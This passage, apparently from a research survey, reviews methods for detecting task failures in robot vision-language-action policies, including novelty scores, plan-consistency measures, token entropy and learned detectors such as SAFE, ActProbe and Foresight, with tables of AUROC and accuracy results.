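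In the later version of their study of perturbed policies, Lee and Har tested how well two detectors of unfamiliar observations identify failures. Over 12 sets of changed LIBERO tasks, the average AUROC was 0.74 for random network distillation (RND) and 0.63 for PCA-kmeans, compared with 0.87 for disagreement between perturbed copies of the policy. The results varied widely between tasks. The table shows two sets in which the researchers changed only the appearance of the objects.

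| Tasks with altered objects | Policy's success rate | RND | PCA-kmeans | Perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 97.8% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Long tasks | 66.6% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

An AUROC of 0.36 is worse than guessing and means failures tended to look more familiar than successes. The good results on the spatial tasks come from only about 11 failures in 500 rollouts. A detector can therefore look excellent or useless under the same type of change, depending on the tasks.

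Evidence from real robots is more favourable to novelty scores. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes RoboART, which predicts how well a policy will perform in new surroundings without running it there. It edits recorded camera images with a generative model, for example by changing the lighting or adding people, and applies an anomaly detector fitted to the policy. In more than 500 trials under 12 changed conditions, the predicted and real success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average, close enough to distinguish a condition with 90% success from one with 30%. But RoboART predicts the average success rate for each condition, so this is compatible with Keller and colleagues' finding that individual starts are hard to rank.

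### When handing over helps

A robot in an unfamiliar situation can ask for help, but this is worthwhile only if the helper would do better. Keller and colleagues used a stronger policy as the helper. It had the same design but had also been trained on the demonstrations missing from the first policy's data. They ranked starting scenes by uncertainty and handed the most uncertain ones to the stronger policy. Their measure was

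referral score = (gain over random referral) / (gain of the best possible ranking over random referral),

with both gains averaged over every share of scenes from none to all. A score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

When scenes from all ten tasks were ranked together, the decoder head scored 0.51, the context head 0.50 and VFD 0.48. Ranking by the number of demonstrations gave 0.52, so these scores again mostly reflect which tasks the training covered. Within tasks, the best score after ten rounds was 0.11. Even ranking by how much the stronger policy had gained in one earlier attempt from each start reached only 0.27, because a single outcome is an unreliable guide to the next.

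Referral within tasks worked better in a second experiment with deliberately changed inputs, where the stronger policy had trained on the same types of change.

| Change | First policy's success | Stronger policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Strong paraphrase | 13% | 58% |
| Synonyms for all object names | 27% | 68% |

The within-task referral score rose to 0.46 for the decoder head and 0.40 for both the context head and VFD. The decoder head's AUROC for failure within tasks was 0.79. Under the other changes, handing over to the stronger policy had no benefit. The first policy handled mild image noise well, a moved camera hurt both policies about equally, and the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the first when something partly hid the target. An unfamiliar input justified handing over only when it exposed a weakness that the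 stronger policy did not share.

All of these results come from one policy architecture in one simulator, with ten tasks and three training runs. Keller and colleagues chose the heads' settings through informal trials and did not compare the heads with scores that take equally little compute, such as the distance to the nearest demonstration. They also did not test human helpers or a handover partway through a task. In the experiments with changed inputs, the policy had trained on every task, so those results do not extend to new skills.

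### Judging a detector by failures

If unfamiliar attempts often succeed, a detector that recognises novelty well may still be a poor failure alarm. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *EqC* that researchers should label rollouts only by whether the task succeeded. An alarm during a successful attempt in a new kitchen then counts as a false alarm, and a failure in a familiar kitchen counts as a missed detection if the detector raises no alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026) also distinguish novelty from failure in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*.

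The detector in EqC uses the way the policy constructs an action. The policy has learned an "energy", a function E that gives one number to each possible action chunk in the current situation. It starts with a random chunk and changes it in small steps that increase the energy. During training, the program sets the slope of E along straight lines from random chunks to demonstrated ones. If d is the whole distance from the random chunk to the demonstrated chunk a, and x is the chunk a fraction t of the way along, then a perfectly trained policy satisfies

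E(a) − E(x) = d² · C(t).

C(t) is a fixed function that falls to zero at the end of the line. In the researchers' version, it is 3.6 at the start and 1.6 halfway. When the robot works by itself, it has no demonstrated chunk, so it uses its own finished chunk in place of a. At the halfway point, the energy is expected to rise by another 1.6d². If it actually has to rise by 0.9d², the mismatch is 0.7. The detector averages the size of this mismatch over all the steps and raises an alarm if the average stays high for several action chunks in a row.

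Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 12,000 simulated rollouts from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, where it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Diff-DAgger, which adds noise to a finished action chunk and measures how badly the network restores it, reached 0.84 on the original policy and 0.89 on the energy-based one. The energy of the finished chunk alone gave only 0.52–0.65. The steepness of the energy at the last step gave about 0.87, so measuring the whole path added only about 0.05.

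The comparison included no detector of unfamiliar observations, so it does not show that EqC's score predicts failure better than novelty does. It also pooled eight conditions, with the policy's success rate ranging from 39% to 94%. Given those rates, a score based only on the condition would have an AUROC of about 0.73. EqC's 0.92 is clearly higher, but part of it may come from separating hard conditions from easy ones, just as a demonstration count separates hard tasks from easy ones. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a wrong action can get a low score if the path towards it is consistent with the learned energy.

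A test on a real two-armed robot gives more direct evidence that EqC's alarms are useful. When the score stayed high, an expert took over and finished the task, and the researchers retrained the policy with the new demonstrations. After 30 takeovers, success at stacking three blocks had risen from 0% to 97%, averaged over three runs. It reached 80% when Diff-DAgger decided when the expert took over and 58% when experienced operators decided. The Diff-DAgger robot used a different policy in that test, but when both methods monitored the same energy-based policy as it learned to fold a garment, EqC's alarms also led to higher success (98% against 82%).

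## Do a policy's own actions show that it is about to fail?

Policies that predict actions in chunks often carry out only the first part of each chunk before planning again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a chunk covers 16 steps and the robot replans after eight, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. When the task is going well, the two plans should nearly agree on those steps. If the policy keeps switching between grasping a cup by the handle and by the rim, the gripper may close between the two. A monitor can measure this disagreement without a second policy, and an unfamiliar scene doesn't raise it as long as the plan stays steady.

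### Comparing each plan with the one before

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, made this idea the first half of a monitor called Sentinel. Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk can mislead, because a policy that learned both the handle and the rim may switch between them by chance. Sentinel therefore generates a batch of chunks each time the robot plans. It then calculates a statistical distance D between the old and new distributions of actions for the overlapping steps. (Action-chunk entropy, by contrast, measures how widely the plans spread at a single moment.) The score after n comparisons is their sum:

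score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ.

STAC keeps a running total of how much the policy's plan changes, so it responds to one large change and also to many small ones, such as constant jitter. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts. STAC was too slow for the real robot in the FAIL-Detect comparison.

In one test, two simulated robots closed a box together. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes. With the new boxes, STAC detected 99% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the successes. Three detectors that compared image embeddings with those of earlier successes flagged every rollout with the new boxes, whether it failed or succeeded.

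### When the plan is steady but wrong

The failures in that test were mostly erratic. A policy can also fail by standing still, drifting away from the table or confidently putting the cup in the wrong place, and its consecutive plans will then agree. A second set of simulated tests produced mostly failures of this kind, and STAC detected only 44% of them.

The other half of Sentinel is a vision-language model that checks progress. It receives a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs "ok" or "failure". The time limit helps because a slow robot can look much like a stuck one. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it flagged every box-closing rollout, including the successes. With video, it caught 77% of the erratic failures and raised false alarms in 9% of the successes.

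Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its two parts detects a failure. In the tests with calm failures, the combination detected 93% of failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stuck robot rarely needs to be stopped immediately. They also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten failed and ten successful rollouts.

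| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

In a 2026 thesis that presents Sentinel again, Agia cautions that it detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

Later work replaced the batch of sampled chunks with the single chunk the robot was going to use anyway. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the gripper positions in the old and new plans and divides the difference by how far the gripper moves in the new plan, so a 1 cm change counts for more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. It smooths the score heavily, since a single change of plan is often harmless. The paper tests two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each pairing of VLA and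 task. It measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures with few false alarms. By that measure, the score beat STAC in nine of the 12 pairings, and it added at most 3 milliseconds per chunk.

The score based on the policy's actions worked best when the robot made fast, jerky movements. When the robot kept retrying the same action or made a "default" movement that did not fit the scene, a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's internal features tended to detect more failures. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

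Calm failures are a particular concern for new tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examines VLAs that repeat a memorised movement when a changed layout or task calls for a different one. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a "phantom grasp", in which the policy identifies the right object but moves towards an average position from its training data. Zhu and colleagues report a failure that their own detector missed. After 60 actions, the robot was making small, unremarkable movements, and the predicted risk of failure was 42%. The robot then hardly moved for more than 100 steps and ran out of time. A robot that has only lifted jars might also respond to "unscrew the lid" by smoothly lifting the jar, and a consistency score would stay low throughout.

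### Two numbers from each action chunk

A detector can also learn from past rollouts which patterns of action come before a failure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, do this with only two numbers per chunk. The temporal consistency error (TCE) measures how much the plan has changed, and the action-chunk magnitude (ACM) measures how large the planned movements are:

TCE = Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖² / [(H − s) · D]

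ACM = √(Σ ‖a_new‖²).

Here H is the number of steps in a chunk, s is the number the robot carries out before replanning, and D is the number of values in each action. The first sum covers the H − s overlapping steps, and the second covers the whole new chunk. ACM is included because normal progress consists of small, smooth movements, while oversized corrections often come before a failure.

Suppose each action is a single sideways movement in centimetres, a chunk has four steps, and the robot replans after two. The old chunk was (1, 1, 2, 2), so the two steps remaining when the robot replans are 2 cm each.

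| New chunk | TCE | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 0), which continues the old plan | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| (−3, −3, 1, 1), which reverses it | 25 | 4.5 |

If the gripper misses the cup but the policy continues towards the shelf, its next chunk may look like the one in the first row. Policies such as OpenVLA predict one action at a time, so their plans do not overlap. For these policies, TCE compares each action with the previous one, which measures jerkiness instead of a change of plan.

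A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, takes in the two numbers and the share of the time limit used so far. It outputs a probability of failure for each chunk, and the robot raises an alarm when the highest probability so far crosses a threshold. Training labels every step of a failed rollout as "failure". The detector has only about 24,000 parameters and takes about 3 milliseconds per chunk.

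Before the rollout starts, a language model turns the instruction into an embedding that sets the initial memory of ActProbe's network. The detector can then treat a wide movement as normal for closing a door but not for placing a cup. Huang and colleagues tested the instruction's effect in five categories of simulated household task. Averaged over the categories, ActProbe's AUROC was 0.77 with the right instruction, 0.75 with another from the same category, 0.67 with no instruction and 0.57 with one from a different category. SAFE-MLP, a detector that reads the policy's hidden states, scored 0.66 in the same test, so most of ActProbe's lead came from combining the actions with the instruction rather than from the actions alone.

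### Early warnings on seen and unseen tasks

The main comparison uses each detector's highest score during the first quarter of a rollout. It covers π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), OpenVLA, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on LIBERO and the household simulator RoboCasa. SAFE-LSTM also reads hidden states, and single-sample STAC compares only one old chunk with one new one. Each cell gives the AUROC on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

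| Policy and simulator | ActProbe | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Single-sample STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.801 / 0.714 | 0.782 / 0.592 | 0.773 / 0.589 | 0.653 / 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.757 / 0.559 | 0.809 / 0.679 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.774 / 0.763 | 0.709 / 0.613 | 0.742 / 0.615 | 0.736 / 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.700 / 0.738 | 0.749 / 0.731 | 0.737 / 0.710 | 0.623 / 0.660 |

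ActProbe and SAFE-MLP perform almost equally on seen tasks, averaging 0.760 and 0.765, but on unseen tasks ActProbe averages 0.738 and SAFE-MLP 0.648. Small differences in the table mean little, since an ablation in the same paper gives 0.747 for ActProbe on unseen LIBERO tasks with π0, where the table gives 0.714. A detector trained on GR00T also worked somewhat on π0.5 without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70 across skill categories.

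Podolinsky and colleagues note that ActProbe's timing results are measured against the length of the rollout, not the moment of the mistake, so an "early" alarm may still come after the cup has fallen. Failed rollouts also usually run until the time limit, so a quarter of a failed rollout tends to last longer than a quarter of a successful one. This gives a detector more chances to reach a high score on failures.

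### Half right on a real robot

Huang and colleagues then tried their detector on a humanoid robot controlled by GR00T. The robot had to pick up a yellow pear or a milk carton and put it in a dish. Neither the objects nor the dish had appeared in the simulated training rollouts. The researchers recorded 12 rollouts of each task and ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards, using thresholds set in simulation. A detector was right if it raised an alarm during a failure or none during a success.

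| Task | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | Single-sample STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

ActProbe did better than the other methods but was right only about half the time. This is no evidence of a useful alarm, because for any 12 rollouts, either always raising an alarm or never raising one is right at least six times. The scores might still have ranked the rollouts sensibly, and the threshold, which came from simulation, might not have suited the real robot, but counts of right and wrong answers cannot show whether this happened.

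The detector was more useful for saving computation in simulation. During reinforcement learning on one task, a continually retrained ActProbe stopped attempts that it predicted would fail. GR00T then reached the same final success rate as with standard training, using 2.9 times fewer simulation steps. Part of the saving may have come from starting a new attempt as soon as one succeeded, which the standard schedule did not do.

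### Token probabilities and the averaging problem

Some VLAs produce actions the way language models produce words. OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven action values into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability. A monitor can use the probability of the chosen bin as a confidence score, or calculate the entropy over all the bins. Both take almost no compute, but neither can be calculated this way for flow-matching policies such as π0, which have no bins. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) describes such measures as capturing uncertainty within the learned policy. They may therefore miss cases where the policy is confidently wrong.

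Simple measures of a policy's uncertainty about its actions have predicted failure poorly. *SAFE* tested the average and extreme values of token probability and entropy on two token-based VLAs. The mean AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the measure and on whether the tasks were seen or unseen. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, attribute part of the problem to averaging over the rollout. A robot may be certain for most of a failed attempt and uncertain only during the few seconds when it fumbles the grasp.

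In an invented example, two rollouts last 200 steps each. In the successful rollout, the entropy is 0.5 at every step except one, where it is 3.0. In the failed rollout, it is 0.3 except during 20 consecutive steps, where it is 2.0.

| Rollout | Average | Highest single step | Highest 20-step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.51 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Failure | 0.47 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both the overall average and the single highest step rank the success as more uncertain than the failure, and only the sliding window ranks them correctly. Tang and colleagues found the same with OpenVLA. The maximum over a whole rollout did worse than the average because successful rollouts also contain brief, harmless spikes in uncertainty. On the long LIBERO tasks, windows of about 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best.

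The full method adds two kinds of weight to the entropy. The first makes entropy count for more or less when an action value has just changed sign, as happens when the arm shakes back and forth. The second is a separate weight for each of the seven action values. An automatic search sets both kinds of weight and the window length. The gripper had the highest weight, or tied for it, in all four sets of tasks. The table shows AUROC.

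| LIBERO tasks | Average entropy | Sliding window | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Long | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

The search used rollouts with known outcomes from the same set of tasks. With settings tuned only on the spatial tasks, the method scored 0.780 on the object tasks, 0.819 on the goal tasks and 0.715 on the long ones. The settings carry over fairly well, though much of the extra gain on the long tasks disappears. These scores use the complete rollout, so they don't show how early an alarm would come. Failures that run until the time limit also contain more windows, which tends to raise their maximum even if the policy is no more uncertain.

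Other researchers also avoid averaging. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network on each token's uncertainty to decide when the robot should ask for help. *LM-X* (2026) raises an alarm when action uncertainty rises abruptly, but not when it is high and stable. For robots that follow navigation instructions, *AdaNav* (2025) reports that short spikes in entropy often occur in successful runs, while entropy that stays high is associated with failure.

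### Do actions carry over better than internal features?

Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene. A detector trained on a few tasks may therefore learn what failure looks like only in those scenes, whereas TCE and ACM contain no information about details such as the colour of a cup. One of their experiments supports this argument. When they also gave ActProbe the gripper's position and velocity, its early AUROC on seen tasks changed by at most 3 points. On unseen tasks it fell from 0.730 to 0.626 for OpenVLA and from 0.733 to 0.689 for GR00T, but stayed the same for π0. Adding these inputs can evidently make a detector less accurate on tasks it wasn't trained on.

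Action-based detection looks weaker in results over whole rollouts. Across the three combinations of policy and simulator in *SAFE* that allow a direct comparison, single-sample STAC, a consistency score, had an average AUROC of 0.74 on both seen and unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP fell from 0.84 on seen tasks to 0.80 on unseen ones, still above STAC, and a Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states fell from 0.86 to 0.70.

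Zhu and colleagues retrained ActProbe and SAFE-MLP on their 1,400 OpenVLA rollouts with changed inputs, holding out one task at a time. They compared all detectors after the same number of actions, so no detector could benefit from failures lasting longer. Their detector, VLA-Scope, averages the policy's hidden states over time and compresses them from 4,096 numbers to 32 before combining them with the actions and the type of change.

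| Detector after 60 actions | AUROC on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.813 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.806 |
| VLA-Scope without hidden states | 0.791 |
| VLA-Scope without actions | 0.834 |
| VLA-Scope with both | 0.850 |

After 30 actions, ActProbe scored 0.760 and SAFE-MLP 0.729, but after 60 they scored almost the same. Once compressed, hidden states did better than actions, so the earlier weakness of hidden-state detectors on unseen tasks may partly reflect how those detectors were built. Adding actions to the compressed hidden states still helped a little. However, in all ten tasks in this test, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate. The scenes differ much less than two real kitchens would, so a detector that relies on appearance was at less of a disadvantage.

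## Can a detector trained on past failures recognise failure in a task it has not seen?

Engineers can train a detector on recordings of a robot's past successes and failures, but they can't collect such recordings for every new task. The detector is useful on a new task only if failures there resemble those on the old tasks.

### How SAFE learns from failures

*SAFE* (NeurIPS 2025) detects failures using vectors from the policy's last layer, just before the network converts them into an action. OpenVLA and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs tokens) produce one vector for every action token. π0 produces one for every step of the action chunk at every flow-matching step. The researchers reduce these to a single embedding e by taking the first vector, the last, both or the average, whichever works best on spare rollouts of the seen tasks.

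The simpler of SAFE's two detectors, SAFE-MLP, has a two-layer network g that rates each embedding separately. It then adds up the ratings:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the score after t steps lies between 0 and t. Training minimises t − s_t at every step of a failed rollout and s_t at every step of a successful one. The score can't fall after a recovery. For example, if the cup slips and the robot picks it up again, the ratings might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the score would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, 1.1 and then 1.3.

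SAFE-LSTM is a small recurrent network whose score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again. Its loss at each step is

−[y · log s_t + (1 − y) · log(1 − s_t)],

where y is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. A score of 0.9 costs 0.1 if the rollout failed and 2.3 if it succeeded.

Both networks are small, to keep them from memorising the training tasks. They train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each decision. Training requires only the outcome of each rollout, so nobody has to mark when the mistake happened. The drawback is that the correct movements before a mistake also get the label "failure".

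### The "failure zone"

The case for transfer between tasks began with a plot of π0-FAST's embeddings. The researchers projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together and uses no information about whether a rollout succeeded. Embeddings from failing rollouts of different LIBERO tasks fell in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one rollout, the embeddings started outside this region and entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

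Evidence in the paper's appendix suggests that the shared region may reflect one common type of breakdown more than failure in general. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions outside the camera's view. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake in various positions, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the projection did not clearly separate failures from successes.

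*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to project OpenVLA's embeddings into two dimensions and also found little separation between successes and failures. A trained detector can still find differences that are not visible in two dimensions, as SAFE did for OpenVLA.

### Results on tasks new to the detector

The researchers ran OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO's ten long tasks, with 50 rollouts per task, and withheld three tasks from the detector's training. They also used SimplerEnv, a simulator that copies scenes from real-robot datasets, with four tasks for each of two robots, and withheld one task per robot. They repeated each test with three random choices of unseen tasks.

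The researchers compared scores at the length of each task's shortest rollout so that detectors could not benefit from failed rollouts being longer. The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks.

| Policy and simulator | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.589 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
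| π0, LIBERO | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.674 |

On average, the nearest-neighbour method was the best alternative to SAFE. Both distance methods in the table also used recorded failures, because their score was the distance to past successes minus the distance to past failures. SAFE's lead therefore comes from what its networks learned rather than from having more data.

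SAFE-MLP's lead over nearest neighbours comes mostly from SimplerEnv, where it was 13.5 points. On LIBERO it averaged only 0.9 points. Scores based on the policy's actions did best for two of the LIBERO policies. STAC, which compares successive plans, reached 0.853 with π0-FAST, and the variation in the gripper command across ten sampled plans reached 0.752 with π0.

On SimplerEnv, the score for detecting failures with Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.884 on seen tasks to 0.528 on unseen ones, while SAFE-MLP's score only fell from 0.895 to 0.848. This may be because an unseen task is far from both the recorded successes and the recorded failures, so the difference between the two distances depends more on the scene than on whether the robot succeeds. But the Mahalanobis result had a standard deviation of 0.32, so it depended heavily on which task was left out of training.

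### New to the detector or new to the policy

SAFE withheld some LIBERO tasks from its detector, but the policies had already trained on them. The SimplerEnv tasks reproduce scenes from the policy's training data. In both cases, the robot was failing at tasks for which it had demonstrations.

The real-robot test comes closest to avoiding this problem. The researchers ran π0-FAST, a policy its developers had trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations called DROID. They collected no demonstrations for the 13 test tasks, which included pressing a button, closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and withheld three tasks from the detector, repeating the test with five random choices of the three. The skills may still have been familiar to the policy, since it could do every task some of the time.

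| Setting | Policy's training on the test tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of three policies | fine-tuned on LIBERO | 0.787 | 0.757 |
| SimplerEnv | trained on the real scenes it copies | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Real robot | no demonstrations collected for these tasks | 0.868 | 0.642 |

On the real robot, SAFE-MLP did well on seen tasks, those whose rollouts it had trained on, even though the policy had received no demonstrations of them in that setting. A detector can therefore recognise failures at such tasks once it has trained on rollouts of the same task. On unseen tasks, its AUROC was 23 points lower, compared with drops of 3 on LIBERO and 5 on SimplerEnv. The best alternative on the unseen real tasks, again a nearest-neighbour method, reached 0.603.

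The comparison does not show that the policy's unfamiliarity with the tasks caused the larger fall. The real tasks were also more varied, and the researchers suggest that failures on them had less in common. The proportion of successes per task differed too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, recorded π0-FAST on the same ten LIBERO tasks and found success rates from 2%, for putting two moka pots on a stove, to 100%, for putting cream cheese and butter in a basket. A detector that could only tell hard tasks from easy ones would probably score above chance on LIBERO, but not on the real robot, where every task had equal numbers of successes and failures, or on SimplerEnv, where each AUROC for unseen tasks covers a single task.

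The timing of some alarms also suggests that SAFE partly recognises difficult situations. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP had already detected 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these alarms must have come from the scene, the instruction or the planned action rather than a visible mistake. They are useful as forecasts, but they don't show that the detector can recognise a mistake as it happens, such as a cup slipping.

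### Training each prediction on the next one

SAFE gives every step of a training rollout the same label, so the detector can associate failure with something that did not cause it. Suppose ten training rollouts reach the point where the gripper is above the cup, and eight of them succeed. One of the two failures is the only rollout with a red tablecloth. The detector may then learn that a red tablecloth means failure.

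Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train the detector to make predictions that agree over time. Let f(h_t) be the predicted chance of success given everything up to step t, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The loss for a rollout of T steps is

Σ [f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1})]² + [f(h_T) − y]²,

where the sum runs from the first step to the last but one. Training compares only the final prediction with the outcome, and compares every earlier prediction with the one that follows it. The target f⁻ comes from a slightly older copy of the network, which makes training more stable. In the example, the start with the red tablecloth gets a target of about 0.8, because eight in ten rollouts succeed from the next point. This is an improvement as long as the tablecloth doesn't affect what happens afterwards.

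Reinforcement learning uses the same rule to estimate how much reward a policy will earn from a given point. For a task that either succeeds or fails, this estimate is the chance of success. The researchers prove that the estimate has the lowest expected squared error. They tested the rule on SAFE's recurrent detector with 21 random choices of unseen tasks. In the table, UniVLA is another token-based VLA, and "error" means the average squared error of the predicted chance of success.

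| Unseen tasks | AUROC, usual training | AUROC, new rule | Error, usual training | Error, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.690 | 0.651 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, real robot | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.567 | 0.684 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.172 | 0.097 |

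The predicted probabilities became more accurate in five of the six settings. In SAFE's own recordings of π0-FAST on the real robot, half of the rollouts succeeded, so always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25. On unseen tasks, the recurrent detector's error was above 0.25 with the usual training and below it with the new rule.

AUROC changed less consistently, rising a lot in two settings, falling by about 4 points in two and hardly changing in the others. The large gain for π0 also looks smaller when compared with the original SAFE-MLP, which scored 0.798 in the same test. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the rule to a network without memory, its AUROC on unseen tasks was lower in all six settings than with ordinary step-by-step training.

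The study also revises SAFE's conclusion that a policy's action probabilities are too weak a signal. The average probability of OpenVLA's chosen actions had an AUROC of 0.48 on unseen LIBERO tasks, no better than guessing. A recurrent network trained on the sequence of probabilities reached 0.727, above SAFE-MLP's 0.695. It reached 0.723 with ordinary training, so the improvement came mainly from learning patterns over time.

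### Recognising failure under a new disturbance

A high AUROC does not show which clues a detector relies on. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* investigates this with a simple detector, a logistic regression on the activations of one OpenVLA layer. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. The detector had to distinguish the last 15 steps before a failure from the other steps of failed rollouts. Its AUROC therefore measures how well it separates individual steps, not whole rollouts as in SAFE.

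The detector's AUROC was 0.972 with the black rectangle, but fell to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image without retraining the detector. A score based on how much the policy's actions changed under small image shifts had an AUROC of only 0.496 with the rectangle. When the researchers altered the colours, the policy succeeded in all 100 rollouts, so there were no failures to detect. This is odd, because the policy had failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images.

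The score of 0.972 probably overstates what the detector learned, because training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The detector might have recognised particular scenes or estimated how far the task had progressed. Estimating progress would be enough to detect failures with no obvious mistake, because the researchers marked those failures as occurring at the time limit. The score of 0.689 is better evidence about new conditions, although those rollouts also began from the same positions.

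Even the most accurate version raised an average of 3.3 warnings per rollout when the images were unaltered. Some may have been justified, since the policy often fails with unaltered images too. But the researchers had set the threshold so that 5% of steps would exceed it, which is 15 steps in a 300-step rollout.

### Predicting what a planned action will do

Whether an image shows a failure often depends on what the robot has just done. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an object resting on a table, which is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after an attempted lift, and correct after the robot has put the object down. Their detector, Foresight, therefore uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action.

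Foresight's world model predicts an embedding of the future scene, which is easier than predicting every pixel. An existing encoder, trained on internet video, turns recent camera images into embeddings. A second network, trained on the robot's rollouts, combines these with the next planned action chunk and predicts the embedding that should follow. The detector takes the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a probability of failure. Like SAFE, it trains only on the outcomes of whole rollouts, but unlike SAFE, it doesn't need the policy's internal features.

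Suppose the gripper is 2 cm to the left of the cup's handle and the plan is to close it and lift. The current image looks normal, but a good world model would predict a raised gripper with the cup still on the table. The detector could then raise an alarm before the gripper closes.

ReAP combines this kind of prediction with a detector that uses only the current image. Liu and colleagues first train the image detector on successful and failed rollouts, with a target that stays at 0 in successes and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in failures. A second network then predicts how the planned action will change the detector's internal representation, and the detector scores the predicted representation. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. When the researchers gave the predictor actions from a different rollout of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from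 76% to 67%, so the planned action contributes to the prediction.

Foresight's main tests used rollouts of the same tasks for training and testing, so they don't measure performance on unseen tasks. Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on unseen tasks by training it on seven of the LIBERO tasks and testing it on the other three with OpenVLA. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Tasks included in training | Unseen tasks |
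|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 77.0% | 67.7% |
| RND | 71.5% | 66.1% |
| SAFE-MLP | 68.7% | 65.3% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| FIPER | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| LogpZO | 53.1% | 59.2% |

ReAP's lead on unseen tasks is too small to be convincing, because its result had a standard deviation of 7 points over three repetitions. RND, which trained only on successes and looks for unfamiliar observations, did about as well as ReAP and slightly better than both versions of SAFE. In this test, training on failures from other tasks gave no clear advantage over RND's approach.

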